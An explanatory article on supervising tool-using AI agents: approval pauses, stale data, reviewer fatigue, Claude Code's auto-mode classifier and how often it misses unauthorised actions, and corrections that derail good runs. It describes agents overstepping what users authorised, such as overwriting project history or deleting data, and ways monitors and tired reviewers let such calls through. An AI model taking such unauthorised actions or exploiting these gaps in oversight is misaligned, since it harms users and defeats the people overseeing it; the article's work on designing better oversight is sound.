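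For a tool-using agent, a developer could assign a loss of 1 to each past run in which the monitor would have let through at least one wrong call. With 199 runs and a 5% target, the threshold could allow up to nine such runs. The developer should record the runs with the monitor switched on, because pauses and a reviewer's corrections change what the agent does next.

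## What a pause does to the run and to the reviewer

While an agent waits for approval, the data it relied on can change. The person who approves its calls may also pay less attention with each request. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, shows how software holds a run during the wait.

### How a run stops and resumes

A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition that code checks for each call. In an example from OpenAI, a support agent has a tool called `cancel_order` that always needs approval, and a user asks it to cancel order 123:

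1. The model writes a call to `cancel_order` with the order number 123.
2. The SDK finds that the tool needs approval and that nobody has decided on this call yet. It records an interruption and doesn't run the tool.
3. The run returns the pending call and a saved state to the application. The final answer can be empty at this point, as OpenAI's *Results and state* explains, because the run hasn't finished.
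4. The application shows the call to a person and records the decision in the saved state.
5. The application passes the state back to the SDK, which continues the same run from the interrupted call.

If the person approves, the tool runs with the arguments the model wrote. If she refuses, the model receives a rejection message, which the application can customize for each call. OpenAI's short example prints the name of each pending call and then approves it automatically, so a developer who copies it has to add a step where someone decides. In a longer example in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a person types "y" or "n".

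The application can store the paused run's state in a database and shut down, so the wait can last for days. The state includes any data the application has attached to the run, and OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in that data. If the developer may change the agent's code during the wait, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and resuming with the matching version of the code.

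### When the data change during the wait

Suppose an agent proposes cancelling order 123, and a reviewer approves the cancellation an hour later. The company allows cancellations only while an order is pending. The order was pending when the agent read it, but the warehouse has since shipped it. The approval is based on an outdated status, so the tool will cancel a shipped order unless something checks the status again first.

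Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three kinds of check for this problem. For order 123, they would work like this:

| Change during the hour | Block if anything in the database changed | Block if the order's record changed | Block if the order is no longer pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse ships the order | Block | Block | Block |
| A colleague adds a note to the order | Block | Block | Allow |
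| Another customer places an order | Block | Allow | Allow |

Checking the status is best because it tests the condition that made the cancellation permissible. In tests on PostgreSQL with 1,600 harmless changes, the check for any change blocked every action, the check on the record blocked 80%, and the check on the condition blocked none. All three stopped every harmful write covered by the researchers' conditions, but the check on the condition missed all five hazards that those conditions didn't cover.

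The check also has to be part of the write. If the application reads the status and then sends a separate command to cancel, the order can ship between the two. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into that gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. A single database command closes the gap:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 123 AND status = 'pending';
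```

If the order has shipped, this command changes zero rows and returns no error. The tool should check for that result and report to the agent that the cancellation didn't happen.

Deleting 403 inactive customers needs more care. The reviewer approved a particular group, and the same filter may match different people a day later, so the approval should list the customer IDs. Customers on the list may also have logged in or received an invoice since the approval, so the tool should delete only those who are still inactive and have no unpaid invoices. Because the invoices are in another table, the check and the deletion should share a transaction that the database cancels if a conflicting change occurs. The software should also check that nobody has withdrawn the permission and that an earlier attempt hasn't already made the change.

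The model shouldn't supply the evidence for these checks. Zheng and colleagues tested a form of the record check that relied on the version number in the model's own call. It let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, because a wrong number can happen to match the changed record. In 43.7% of its calls, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the software recorded the number itself, no unsafe writes got through.

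Asking the model for its confidence again wouldn't solve the problem either. In the same study, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.57, and 87% of proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence ranges. The models couldn't have known about changes they hadn't seen, so an agent would have to reread the order before its confidence could reflect the new status.

### How carefully people review

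Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but a person can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

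An experiment in the August post gives much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the result to support its automated alternative. Still, a reviewer would have to be far more careful than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

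The share of wrong calls a reviewer misses affects the confidence threshold below which an agent should pause. With a loss of 1,000 from a wrong action and 20 from a pause, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.98 for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses 86.4% of wrong calls, the threshold falls to 1 − 20/(1,000 × 0.136), or about 0.85. If she misses 95%, it falls to 0.60. Pausing more often can make each pause less useful if it leads her to miss more wrong calls.

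Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from more than one AI agent approved about nine percentage points more of it over time, and the increase was similar for three different agents. The study was too small to rule out that approvals rose because the code improved.

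Some requests also give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file.

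### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode has a language model review commands in place of the user. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, because these actions are harmless or easy to inspect later. For other actions, a quick first check flags any that might be dangerous, and a slower second check reasons about those. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to allow a bad action.

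In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for unauthorised actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

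The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than the testers did. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it allowed, so an added reviewer who was no more careful than they were would have caught very few. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated review also missed dangerous actions in a separate test with deliberately ambiguous requests.

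Claude Code's auto mode usually doesn't pause the run after blocking a call. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm often adds only one attempt. After three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to take over approvals.

### Interruptions by users and questions from the model

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

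Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%). An interruption helps only if the user notices the mistake in time, which is unlikely when a deletion takes nine seconds, as one did at PocketOS.

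Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval for an action (11%). This suggests Claude recognises some of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic didn't measure whether the questions came at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons, so the figures don't show that a monitor could rely on Claude to ask before a harmful action.

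### Matching approvals to risk

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends letting read-only actions run, having one person approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company. Ordinary software should assign the risk level, because a prompt injection could cause a language model to rate a dangerous call as harmless.

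Even one approval per low-risk change could be too many for a coding agent, which may edit dozens of files in a run. It would be better to let the agent make easily undone changes without approval and save the reviewer's attention for the rest. Those may be rare, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API were irreversible, although the estimate relied on Claude's classifications.

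Many toolkits reduce the number of approval requests by letting the reviewer approve future calls in advance. OpenAI's SDK can remember an approval of a tool for the rest of the run. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a toolkit that lets a person reply "trust" to approve calls to the same tool for the rest of the session. In its example, a person trusts `delete_files` to delete old logs in a temporary folder. The agent could then delete files elsewhere without asking. AWS recommends limiting such approvals to a particular command, set of arguments or resource, and excluding high-risk actions or asking again at intervals. Strands Agents also lets developers name tools that always require approval.

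For the requests that remain, AWS advises showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. For example, a request to delete 403 customers should at least list a few of them and show how the agent defined "inactive". AWS also recommends recording who approved each action and when. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many teams may be unable to tell whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

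### When a correction ruins a good run

Automatic corrections can make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise have completed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a critic, a small language model they trained to predict failure from an agent's steps. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software intervened in one of two ways. It either undid the agent's last action and had it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that the task might fail. The researchers tested each method with and without recalibrating the critic, and allowed up to three interventions per run. The table gives the agent's success rate alone and with whichever of the four versions did best:

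| Test | Agent | Without the critic | Best version with the critic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100 questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA (30 assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld (202 household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
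| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it. Even there, only Qwen's gain was clearly too large to be chance. MiniMax's losses were much too large to be chance.

In one HotpotQA run, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo", to a question about Cantonese slang. After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required. MiniMax often ran out of steps before answering, and the share of its HotpotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

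Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen on HotpotQA, and at every one the agent did worse with the critic than without it. When they intervened at random, but as often as the critic did, the agent succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 51% with the critic at its usual threshold. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the interruptions themselves.

### The break-even success rate

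Let s be the agent's success rate without interventions. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that interventions turn into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that they turn into failures. The change in the success rate is:

(1 − s)r − sd

Interventions help only if they rescue more runs than they ruin, which means s < r/(r + d), where s is the agent's success rate without interventions, r is the fraction of failing runs that interventions rescue, and d is the fraction of successful runs that they ruin. If r = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the break-even success rate is one third. If the agent would succeed in 50 of 100 runs, interventions rescue five failures and ruin ten successes. If it would succeed in only 20, they rescue eight and ruin four. Vasudev and colleagues use the equivalent condition p > d/(r + d), where p = 1 − s is the failure rate.

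In one pass over the 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic. With the critic, seven of the 42 failures became successes (r = 17%) and 11 of the 58 successes became failures (d = 19%). Qwen's 58% was well above the break-even success rate of about 47%, so the interventions reduced the number of correct answers by four.

r and d already depend on when the critic intervenes, so a better critic can lower d by leaving good runs alone. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the limit of this improvement with an oracle, a hypothetical critic that intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, the oracle raised success by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. The gains are small because the agents recovered in only 11% to 18% of the failing runs. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have raised success by 6.7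 to 11.0 points, which fits the finding that restarts worked better for web-research agents.

Vasudev and colleagues sensibly recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to measure s, r and d before using a critic, but a pilot that small gives only rough estimates. In their own 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded about one time in ten, so the estimated disruption rate of 56% came from very few successful runs. Rates from one kind of task also can't safely predict those for another. The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA show more recoveries than disruptions for Qwen and GLM, which doesn't match the losses in its main results, so those rates aren't reliable enough for a developer to reuse.

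### Why human approval may have a different effect

Vasudev and colleagues tested automatic corrections, not pauses for human approval. Their software undid an action or told the agent that it might be failing, and both can lead the agent to abandon a good plan. When a person approves a call in OpenAI's SDK, the call runs as the model wrote it, and the model need not receive any criticism. So an approval is unlikely to disrupt a good run in the same way, although the data can still go out of date during the delay.

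A refusal is more like the study's interventions, because the agent has to change its plan. The reviewer's refusal can include an explanation of what is wrong, as the airline gates' refusals did, but an explanation doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with one that the agent's own model wrote for the situation, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. They didn't test explanations from a person who knew the correct answer.

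The break-even condition also counts every failed run equally. That is reasonable for trivia questions, but an agent that deletes a production database does far more harm than one that stops without finishing. A pause before an irreversible action can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers the share of completed tasks. To find out whether it is, a developer would need to measure how often reviewers stop harmful calls, how often they refuse good ones and how much harm each mistake causes.
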